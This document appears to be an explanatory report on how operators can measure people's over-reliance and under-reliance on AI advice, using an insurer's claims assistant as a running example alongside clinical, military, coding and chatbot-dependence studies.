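### The two basic rates

Over-reliance and under-reliance can each be expressed as a rate:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

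under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Suppose the insurer's assistant reads 200 repair bills and recommends paying or querying each one. It is right about 160 of them. The clerk rejects 20 of the 160 right recommendations, so her under-reliance is 12.5%. She accepts 24 of the 40 wrong ones, so her over-reliance is 60%.

Her manager could not detect the problem just by counting how often she agreed with the assistant. She agreed on 164 of the 200 bills, or 82%, which looks well matched to the assistant's 80% accuracy. But she made the right decision on only 156 bills, or 78%, so the insurer would have done slightly better by letting the assistant decide alone.

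Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *O* the over-reliance rate and *U* the under-reliance rate. In yes-or-no decisions, a person who reviews the AI's advice improves on it only if

(1 − a)(1 − O) > aU

The left side is the share of cases in which the person corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which they wrongly overrule it. For the clerk, these are 8% and 10%. The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the assistant were right 95% of the time and the clerk still caught 40% of its mistakes, she would make the results worse by rejecting more than about 2% of its correct recommendations. This may partly explain why a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, reported by Medical Economics, found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

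An over-reliance rate of 60% is realistic. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one.

Many published rates look far lower because researchers divide by all cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. Calculated this way, the clerk's 60% would be 12%. This rate also falls whenever the AI makes fewer mistakes, even if people are no better at catching them.

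### Asking for an answer before and after the advice

The basic rates don't show what the clerk would have done without the assistant. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, recommend having people decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. Suppose the clerk does this for the same 200 bills.

| What the clerk did | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
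|---|---|---|
| Gave the assistant's answer before seeing it | 130 | 20 |
| Disagreed at first, then switched | 10 | 4 |
| Disagreed and kept her own answer | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 160 | 40 |

Her first answers were right on 150 bills, or 75%, so the advice helped her a little. It misled her only four times. On the other 20 bills where she accepted wrong advice, she had already made the same mistake before seeing it. Those mistakes still cost the insurer money, but telling her to be more sceptical of the AI would not prevent them, because she would need to get better at reading repair bills.

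Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures that count only the cases in which the AI could have changed the result. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer. The clerk did so on 10 of 30 bills, or 33%. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong, which she did on 16 of 20, or 80%. By these measures, she seems to trust the assistant too little, because she ignored two thirds of the advice that could have corrected her. Her 60% over-reliance had suggested the opposite.

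Both measures have to be read together, as the experiment in the same paper shows. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right about half of the selected reviews. Participants kept a right first answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched to wrong advice the other 28.1% of the time and to right advice only 29.6% of the time, so they seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong.

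When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, participants switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. This is better evidence that they were distinguishing right advice from wrong, though the rise in switching to right advice was only just statistically significant.

Asking people for a first answer may change how they behave. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The insurer's staff normally see the assistant's recommendation first, so a test that asked for their own answer first would probably understate their usual over-reliance. The insurer could avoid this by having a randomly chosen group of staff work without the assistant. Comparing the groups would show how the assistant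 changed accuracy on average, but not which decisions it changed.

### Trusting too much or trusting the wrong advice

Someone can follow advice too often, or can follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these problems by comparing a person's results with the best results that somebody could have achieved using the same information. Their method uses four scores:

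- B is the person's actual score.
- R₀ is the score from always using the AI's answer or always using the person's own first answer, whichever is better.
- R is the best possible score from choosing between the two answers case by case.
- Rₘ is the best possible score for someone who sides with the AI as often as this person did, but in the most suitable cases.

The losses are then

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

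discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

The clerk and the assistant disagreed at first on 50 bills. If she had always chosen the correct answer when either of them had it, she would have got 180 bills right, so R is 90%. R₀ is the assistant's own accuracy, 80%. She switched to the assistant's answer on 14 bills. If all 14 switches had been to correct advice, she would have scored 82%, which is Rₘ. Her actual score, B, was 78%. Her reliance loss is therefore 0.8 and her discrimination loss is 0.4.

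By this measure, switching too seldom lost her more points than switching on the wrong bills. Urging her to trust the assistant wouldn't necessarily recover the full eight points, because R is calculated as if she also chose perfectly when to switch. If she accepted every recommendation, she would gain two points. She may be unable to choose perfectly if the bill doesn't contain the necessary information, so Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower estimate of the best possible score.

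The distinction changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Misjudging which questions to accept its advice on reduced it much more. These people needed help recognising the questions on which the AI was likely to fail, and a general warning about AI would have done little for them.

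The scores can also be amounts of money, which matters when some mistakes cost more than others. Paying £12,000 for a £1,200 repair costs the insurer far more than querying a bill that turns out to be correct, but each counts as one error in the basic rates.

### How far studies disagree

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance, nine used relative self-reliance and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI.

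Approaches also differ in how they classify cases where a person and the AI independently make the same mistake. The traditional approach counts these as over-reliance, Schemmer and colleagues leave them out, and a third approach classifies them as "detrimental reliance". The choice affects 20 of the clerk's bills. She over-relied on 24 of 40 pieces of wrong advice (60%) under the traditional approach, but on 4 of 20 (20%) under Schemmer and colleagues' approach.

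Two papers may therefore report over-reliance rates of 60% and 20% for identical behaviour. Researchers could largely solve this by publishing the counts for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, so that anyone could calculate the measure they prefer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) partly addresses the problem by defining six measures side by side, including agreement, switching and both relative rates.

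But agreeing on measures would not make the results apply to workplaces. Twenty of the 22 experiments used laypeople, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Experiments with professionals are rarer but more informative.

### Experiments with professionals

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians tested had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to look at the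 advice.

The physicians who got only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who got some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but the trial had no group without ChatGPT. Some physicians may have followed an error into a wrong diagnosis, while others may have done worse only because they lacked the sound advice the comparison group received. The trial is good evidence that even trained physicians do worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, but weaker evidence that they do worse with flawed advice than with no advice.

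A larger American experiment did measure how clinicians performed without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. They decided whether each patient needed treatment for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. They assessed three cases alone and then six with an AI's predictions, but half did not see the predictions the researchers had marked as harmful.

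On the conditions where the AI's predictions were nearly all wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions. Clinicians were wrong 38% of the time without the AI, so it probably accounts for only about 12 percentage points of the 50% error rate with it. An auditor who saw only the results with the AI might attribute all the errors to it.

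Soldiers who use AI to identify targets can also rely on it too much or too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants looked briefly at an aircraft, decided whether it was friendly or hostile, received advice and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with advice from an AI, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the rates per piece of wrong advice would be roughly double. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

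Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped them use AI well. But the cadets were also much better at the task itself. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft, compared with 52% for the public, which is about the rate expected from guessing. People who can identify an aircraft themselves have less need for good judgment about when to rely on AI. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets.

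Radiologists have shown both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

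In an experiment they first described in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave good advice too little weight and treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own.

Two opinions based on the same X-ray are not independent evidence. If the radiologist and the AI are both reacting to the same shadow, a radiologist who counts it twice will be far too confident. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still be too easily reassured when it agrees. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, cases should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

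The two radiology studies don't directly contradict each other. Dratsch and colleagues built up participants' trust and then deliberately showed them many wrong suggestions, so they had more chances to see over-reliance. When a study plants few errors, most of the advice is correct, and there are more chances to see people fail to use it.

A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, may be another example of waste. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed fictitious patients with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model may have rejected right answers, or they may have asked worse questions than the researchers did and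 never received those answers. To measure under-reliance, researchers have to record the advice each physician saw.

### Planting test cases in everyday work

An operator can run part of an experiment during ordinary work by planting test cases to which it already knows the answer. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test.

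The insurer could take closed claims on which the assistant made a mistake, change the names and dates, and put them back into the clerks' queue with the original wrong recommendation. Real mistakes are better than invented ones, which may be too obvious or too subtle. The insurer would also need to include claims with correct recommendations, since a clerk who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

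A letter is harder to score than a recommendation to pay. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly right, or a matter of opinion. The insurer could still test the parts of a letter that have a definite answer, such as the amount, the customer's name and the date of the accident, but it could not test the letter's tact this way.

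Rejecting a planted error should take as much work as rejecting a real one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If clerks can reject a test letter with one click but normally have to rewrite a bad letter themselves, the test will overstate how careful they are.

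The greatest danger is that a planted error has real consequences. A clerk might approve a test claim and the insurer might pay it, so the payment system has to block every test claim, even if the clerk forwards it to a colleague. A hospital can't safely attach a false recommendation to the record of a patient awaiting treatment. It can use old scans in separate sessions, but staff will then know they are being tested.

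Planted errors also make the AI look worse than it is. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 claims and is wrong on 50. If the insurer adds 50 planted errors, the clerks see 100 mistakes in 1,050 claims, and the apparent error rate rises from 5% to 9.5%. Some clerks may respond by rejecting more good advice. Others may check more carefully, and the test would then understate their usual over-reliance. In earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, which supports this second concern. Planting 10 errors instead of 50 would raise the apparent rate only to about 6%.

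### How many cases an operator needs

Small tests give very imprecise rates. If people accept a share *p* of *n* pieces of wrong advice, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The clerk accepted 60% of 40 wrong recommendations. The margin of error is about 15 points, so her true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 75%. To reduce the margin to five points, the insurer would need about 370 wrong recommendations.

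Wrong advice becomes harder to find as AI improves. To find 370 mistakes, the insurer would have to check about 1,850 cases if the assistant is right 80% of the time, 7,400 if it is right 95% of the time, and 37,000 if it is right 99% of the time. Planted errors are appealing because the insurer already knows where they are.

Judging individuals is harder still. If a clerk accepts six of ten planted errors, the data are consistent with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. That range is too wide to justify the insurer disciplining her or praising a colleague who accepted four.

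Testing a few people many times does not solve the problem, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Suppose ten clerks each receive 40 planted errors, and the correlation between any two decisions by the same clerk is 0.1. The 400 results contain about as much information about clerks in general as 82 independent results would. The insurer would learn more by giving 40 clerks ten errors each.

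### Auditing a sample afterwards

An audit avoids the risks of planting by checking real decisions after staff have made them. An experienced claims handler could take a random sample of finished claims and work out the right answer to each from the original papers. She shouldn't see the assistant's recommendation or the clerk's decision until she has decided on her own answer, or she may over-rely on them herself.

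If the assistant is accurate, a simple random sample of its advice will contain few mistakes. The insurer can find more by auditing a larger share of the claims on which clerks rejected the advice, where mistakes are more common. It then corrects for the uneven sampling in the calculation. Suppose clerks accepted the assistant's advice on 9,000 claims and rejected it on 1,000. The auditor checks 5% of the first group and half of the second.

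| | Claims | Audited | Wrong advice found | Estimated wrong advice in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,000 | 450 | 9 | 180 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 500 | 160 | 320 |

The estimated over-reliance is 180/(180 + 320), or 36%. Ignoring the different sampling rates would wrongly give 9/169, or about 5%. The 36% is uncertain because it depends on only nine accepted mistakes, and chance variation in that count alone could put the true rate between about 20% and 52%.

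The same audit provides an estimate of under-reliance. The advice was right on 340 of the 500 rejected claims that the auditor checked, which suggests that clerks rejected about 680 right recommendations out of 9,500, or roughly 7%.

### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes the right answer emerges in the normal course of work, as when a garage returns a duplicate payment or a biopsy shows whether a patient had cancer. The operator can then compare the outcome with the advice, provided it saved exactly what the AI recommended and what the person decided. By then, the provider may have replaced the model, so the result may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

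Known outcomes are also a biased sample. An underpaid customer will probably complain, while an overpaid one may keep quiet. The insurer would therefore find more of the cases in which a clerk accepted a recommendation to underpay than to overpay.

A user's decision can prevent anyone from learning the right answer. If an AI warns of cancer and the doctor dismisses the warning, the patient may not have the biopsy that would show whether the warning was correct. Suppose doctors dismiss 100 warnings, 20 of them correct, and only five of those 20 patients are later diagnosed. A hospital that relied on later diagnoses would count five cases of under-reliance and miss 15. It could get a better estimate by offering further tests to a random sample of patients whose doctors had dismissed a warning.

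A bad outcome doesn't always mean the decision was bad. If the evidence made cancer very unlikely, a doctor may have been right to reject the AI's warning even if the patient turns out to have cancer. For such cases, the hospital would do better to ask reviewers what the evidence supported at the time, without telling them the outcome.

### When people know about the tests

Clerks who know that some claims are tests will probably read all their claims more carefully. If the insurer tests them for only one month, it may underestimate their over-reliance during the rest of the year. This matters less if testing is permanent, because the extra care then becomes part of ordinary work.

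Secret tests might capture more natural behaviour, but only until the first clerk finds out. Staff may then suspect that any strange claim is a test, and they may resent a manager who gave them false papers. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that tests occur but not when, and to use the results to improve the system before using them to judge anyone.

Clerks may still learn to recognise the tests, because a planted claim might have an unusual reference number or come from a garage that closed last year. The insurer can check for this by comparing how often clerks catch planted errors with how often they catch the real ones that its audit finds. If clerks catch 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of comparable real ones, they have probably learned to spot the tests.

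## Signs of over-reliance in everyday work

Planted test cases and audits work only where someone can establish the right answer. But there is no single correct reply to a grieving customer, and finding the best design for a program may take longer than writing it. For most work, operators therefore look in usage records for signs that people have stopped checking the AI's output, though each of these signs can also have an innocent explanation.

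### What usage records show

The simplest sign is accepting the AI's output without editing it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring this with edit distance, the number of characters a person inserts, deletes or replaces, adjusted for the length of the text. At the insurer, a clerk who corrects "£12,000" to "£1,200" makes two changes in a letter of perhaps 1,500 characters, so by this measure she seems to have accepted nearly all of it, even though she checked the sum. A colleague who rewrites the greeting seems less reliant because he changes more characters, but he may not have checked the sum at all.

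Accepting a reliable tool's output unread can also be sensible. Suppose an assistant makes a mistake in one letter in 200, and a clerk who checks its letters catches 80% of the mistakes. If a check takes five minutes and her time costs £30 an hour, each check costs £2.50, and one check in 250 prevents a mistake. Checking is therefore worth the money only if the average mistake costs more than £625. It would be reasonable for her to accept letters about small sums unread, but not a letter about a £12,000 payment. A high acceptance rate is more worrying if it is just as high for expensive decisions as for trivial ones. Someone who never checks anything also won't notice if an update makes the assistant worse.

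The time between output and approval is most informative when it is very short. A clerk who approves a 400-word letter after four seconds has not read it. A long delay is weak evidence that she read it, because the letter may have sat on her screen while she was at lunch.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found signs of over-reliance among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the code probably just waited longer in a queue, so a manager who took the longer times for growing care would probably be mistaken.

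Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had begun to approve AI agents' code by reflex. Approval of this code rose much more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything. The evidence that they became careless is weaker. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but comments could fall even if everyone read as carefully as before, because reviewers have to explain the changes they want but don't have to explain an approval. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. If the agents improved, or reviewers learned which tasks to give them, approving more of their code was reasonable.

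Records of which sources a user opened come closer to showing whether the user checked the AI's output. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may reveal over-reliance that other measures miss. But a clerk with the paper bill on her desk can check it without opening the scan. Users can also open a source without reading it, and staff who know that their employer counts clicks can easily do so to raise their count.

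Programmers can check AI-written code by running tests. But if an agent wrote both the program and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding of the task. Agents can also run tests automatically, so the log may contain many results that no person looked at. A developer who tries the program by hand, on the other hand, may leave no record of testing.

Errors found later, through complaints or emergency repairs, are stronger evidence because something went wrong. The insurer would still need to compare the error rate with that of similar claims handled without the assistant, since a team that sends more letters will make more mistakes. For open-ended work, Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining over-reliance as relying on the AI and not achieving the desired outcome. This definition is practical when nobody can say which advice was right, but it would count a job application written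 with AI as over-reliance if the applicant lost to someone better qualified.

An outage shows how people perform without an AI assistant. If an insurer's staff take twice as long to process claims that day, that mainly shows that the assistant saves time. A rise in mistakes would be more worrying, but it may not appear if staff postpone the hard claims until the assistant returns. Planned sessions without the assistant, using randomly chosen claims, would be a fairer test.

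None of these signs is strong enough to judge an individual by. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), a proposal for tracking how organisations take up AI, recommends measuring only groups, partly because scoring individuals would amount to surveillance and make the usage data less reliable. A team that edits AI output less each month while its customers complain more is a good candidate for an audit, which can establish whether its members are accepting wrong advice.

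### The Offloading Score

Two developers can produce similar programs with equal amounts of AI-written code but work in very different ways. One might ask for help with small parts and check each, while the other hands over the whole task. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference by estimating how much work each person would have had to do without the AI.

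Their software records the screen, mouse and keyboard, and a language model divides the recording into steps. For each step that involved AI, a model then lists the steps an average developer would have needed to get to the same point alone. If *n* is the number of steps in the real session and *m* the number in the imagined session without AI, then

offloading score = (m − n) / m

The score is the share of steps that the AI saved, from 0 for none to near 1 for almost all.

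In an example on the *Offloading Score* project page, a developer accepts an AI's changes to make a game fit a phone screen. The model estimates that this step would have taken nine steps without AI, including finding the layout files, editing them and testing the game at several screen widths. If 17 of a session's 150 steps involve AI and each replaces eight human steps, the session would have taken 133 + 136 = 269 steps without AI. That is 119 more than it took with AI, so the score is 119/269, or 0.44.

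To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues had 40 freelance developers build small web apps with whatever AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are rushed, so a valid measure should give the one-hour group a higher score. That group averaged 0.451, compared with 0.308 for the four-hour group. The two groups rated the task as about equally mentally demanding. The one-hour group had a higher share of AI-written code, but that difference could be due to chance.

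This is decent evidence for the score, but a much simpler measure also distinguished the two groups. AI was involved in 16.4% of steps in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group, a statistically significant difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that imagining the session without AI, the hardest part of the method to get right, adds much. When 20 participants rated imagined steps from their own sessions, they clearly agreed that a little over 60% were plausible, and the figure rises to over 85% when neutral ratings are included.

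The score measures how much work people hand over, not whether the AI was right, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that they were harmed. To look for harm, Padmakumar and colleagues asked each developer ten questions about how their own program worked, such as how it stored a user's history. A model then marked the answers against the code. Developers with higher scores understood their programs slightly less well (a correlation of −0.145), and the score accounted for about 2% of the variation in understanding.

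Leaving out a cluster of 11 people with moderate or high scores and good understanding strengthened the correlation to −0.440, which was bound to happen because they fitted the pattern worst. There was some reason to treat them separately, since they may have been learning from the AI. Five of them said they had used it for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model. By contrast, several people with high scores and poor understanding said in interviews that they could have done the work themselves, and some didn't know about features the AI had added. The distinction is plausible, but a proper test would identify the learners in a new group of people before anyone marked their answers.

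The threshold for "too much" comes from the same data. Padmakumar and colleagues chose an average mark of 0.33, the mark for a "partially correct" answer, as good enough understanding. They then fitted a line to the results of the remaining developers and counted a score as over-reliance if the line predicted a mark below 0.33. They offered this cut-off as an illustration. A company that wanted its developers to understand more of their code would get a lower threshold from the same data, and one that only needed a prototype might not care whether they understood it at all.

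An employer that used the score would have to record its employees' screens and keystrokes, which is a lot of surveillance for such an uncertain signal. The score is easier to defend as a way for developers to examine their own habits, which is one of the uses Padmakumar and colleagues suggest.

### When the AI acts by itself

Relying on an agent means letting it act. By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before each action, such as running a command, but users could turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared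 with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

Users who approve more actions automatically and also interrupt more often may be supervising better. Someone who approves every action can correct Claude at the next prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt, but they give most of their attention to harmless commands. An experienced user can let Claude run, watch where the work is going and step in when it goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which fits this explanation. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

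There are other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions also liked Claude Code enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stressed that experienced users do not intervene much more often, and they still do not intervene in about 91% of turns.

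Rare interruptions don't prove neglect either. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Judging the quality of supervision requires knowing how many of Claude's mistakes users stopped in time, which neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate measures.

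Watching an agent is also a poor substitute for approving its actions beforehand when they cannot be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions in a broad sample of its customers' agents were irreversible, and programmers can usually test or undo a change. At the insurer, though, a clerk who interrupted an agent just after it had paid a claim would be too late. Payments should therefore need prior approval, even if the agent does everything else without it.

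People may not read what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. The 97% does not prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, so they do not approve everything, although they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

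Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. It replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful in real work. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50 of them.

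Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Since then, a session without manual approvals may mean only that the user kept the default setting, so an increase from February's 20% and 40% could reflect the product change rather than growing trust.

### Loss of skill

Dependence on AI can also show up months later, when people have become worse at doing the work alone. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish relying too much on AI in a particular case (over-reliance) from habitually letting it replace one's own judgment (overdependence), and note that either can occur without the other. A doctor whose AI is always right never accepts wrong advice, but she may still lose the ability to diagnose patients herself.

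Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs that doctors at four Polish clinics lost skill after the clinics introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI's introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

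An operator can detect a loss like this only if it knows how well people worked before they had the AI. The insurer could have its clerks assess repair bills without the assistant before the launch and again each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70%, it would need about 1,250 bills in each round, so a test of a small team could reliably detect only a much larger loss.

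Some loss of skill is harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of calculators, which have made people slower at mental arithmetic but are so reliable that this rarely matters. Loss of skill matters more at the insurer, where clerks are supposed to catch the assistant's mistakes.

### Incident reports

Over-reliance is sometimes discovered only when someone reports the harm it caused. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They used three language models to check each report for over-reliance and counted only the reports that all three classified as involving it.

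Their criteria for over-reliance cover cases in which people followed an AI without adequate checking, became inattentive because they trusted it, or let it decide alone when human judgment was needed. They exclude system errors in which over-reliance played no part, as well as scams and other malicious uses. The insurer's clerk over-relies on the system if she approves the misread £12,000 bill without looking, but if she spots the mistake and corrects it, the case is only a system error. The criteria also exclude a customer who believes the outsider's letter about bank details, because they do not count being deceived by AI-written text as relying on an AI.

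The models labelled 147 of the 1,339 incidents as over-reliance. To check the labels, one researcher classified 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers. The researcher and the models each labelled 37 incidents as over-reliance, but only 26 incidents were in both sets, so precision and recall were both about 70%.

Recall across the whole database is probably much lower, because the 100 incidents included far more labelled cases than a random sample would. The researcher found over-reliance in 11 of the 63 incidents that the models had not labelled. If the same share held for the other 1,192 incidents in the database, the models missed about 208 cases. They labelled roughly 103 correctly, so they found about a third of the estimated 310 cases.

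Even a perfect count of the database's entries would not show how common over-reliance is. Lawyers who cite court cases that an AI invented may make the news, but a clerk who relies on an AI and overpays a garage probably won't. The database is more useful for learning what kinds of over-reliance occur.

The insurer could learn more from its incident reports if they recorded what the assistant recommended, what the clerk looked at before accepting the recommendation, and whether she had enough time to check it.

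## Detecting emotional dependence on chatbots

A person can become harmfully dependent on a chatbot even if it never tells them anything false. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every evening whether her friends are annoyed with her. Each reply is kind and sensible. After six months, she sees her friends less, and she can't settle an argument with her sister until the chatbot has told her what to say. An auditor who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong.

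*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that over-reliance on advice has a fairly clear threshold, which is accepting advice that is wrong. Emotional support has no such threshold, because nobody can say how many comforting messages are too many. The paper therefore defines emotional over-reliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's ability to decide things alone. It records harm separately, since someone can rely heavily on a chatbot without being harmed.

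### From a definition to a number of people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company measures emotional reliance. OpenAI writes a detailed guide to what counts as worrying, which outside clinicians review. The guide covers signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI then looks for these signs in real conversations and estimates how many users and messages show them. It applies the same method to suicide and severe mental illness.

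ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which also gives the numbers of people in the last column.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
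| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice. OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that might change materially, and gave no margin of error. It also said it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

Those errors matter a lot at such low rates. Suppose 0.15% is the share of users the software flags. If it catches half of the attached users and flags no one else, the true share is 0.3%, or 2.4 million people. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, the true share is about 0.1%, or 800,000.

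### Whether human raters agree

A classifier can't be much better than the human judgments used to check it. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 of its models' replies in serious mental health situations, and they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the clinicians were about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. OpenAI did not publish a figure for how often they would agree that a particular user, rather than a reply, showed signs of dependence.

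Nguyen and colleagues came closer to answering it. They studied 114 chat histories that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, two apps on which people talk to AI companions. Between three and five researchers read each history and marked every user message for 14 behaviours, such as treating the AI as a real companion or telling it that there is no need to talk to anyone else. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

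α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The median alpha for the 14 behaviours was 0.73, which is respectable for such a subjective task. But the raters were co-authors who had practised together on the same codebook, so clinicians new to it might agree less.

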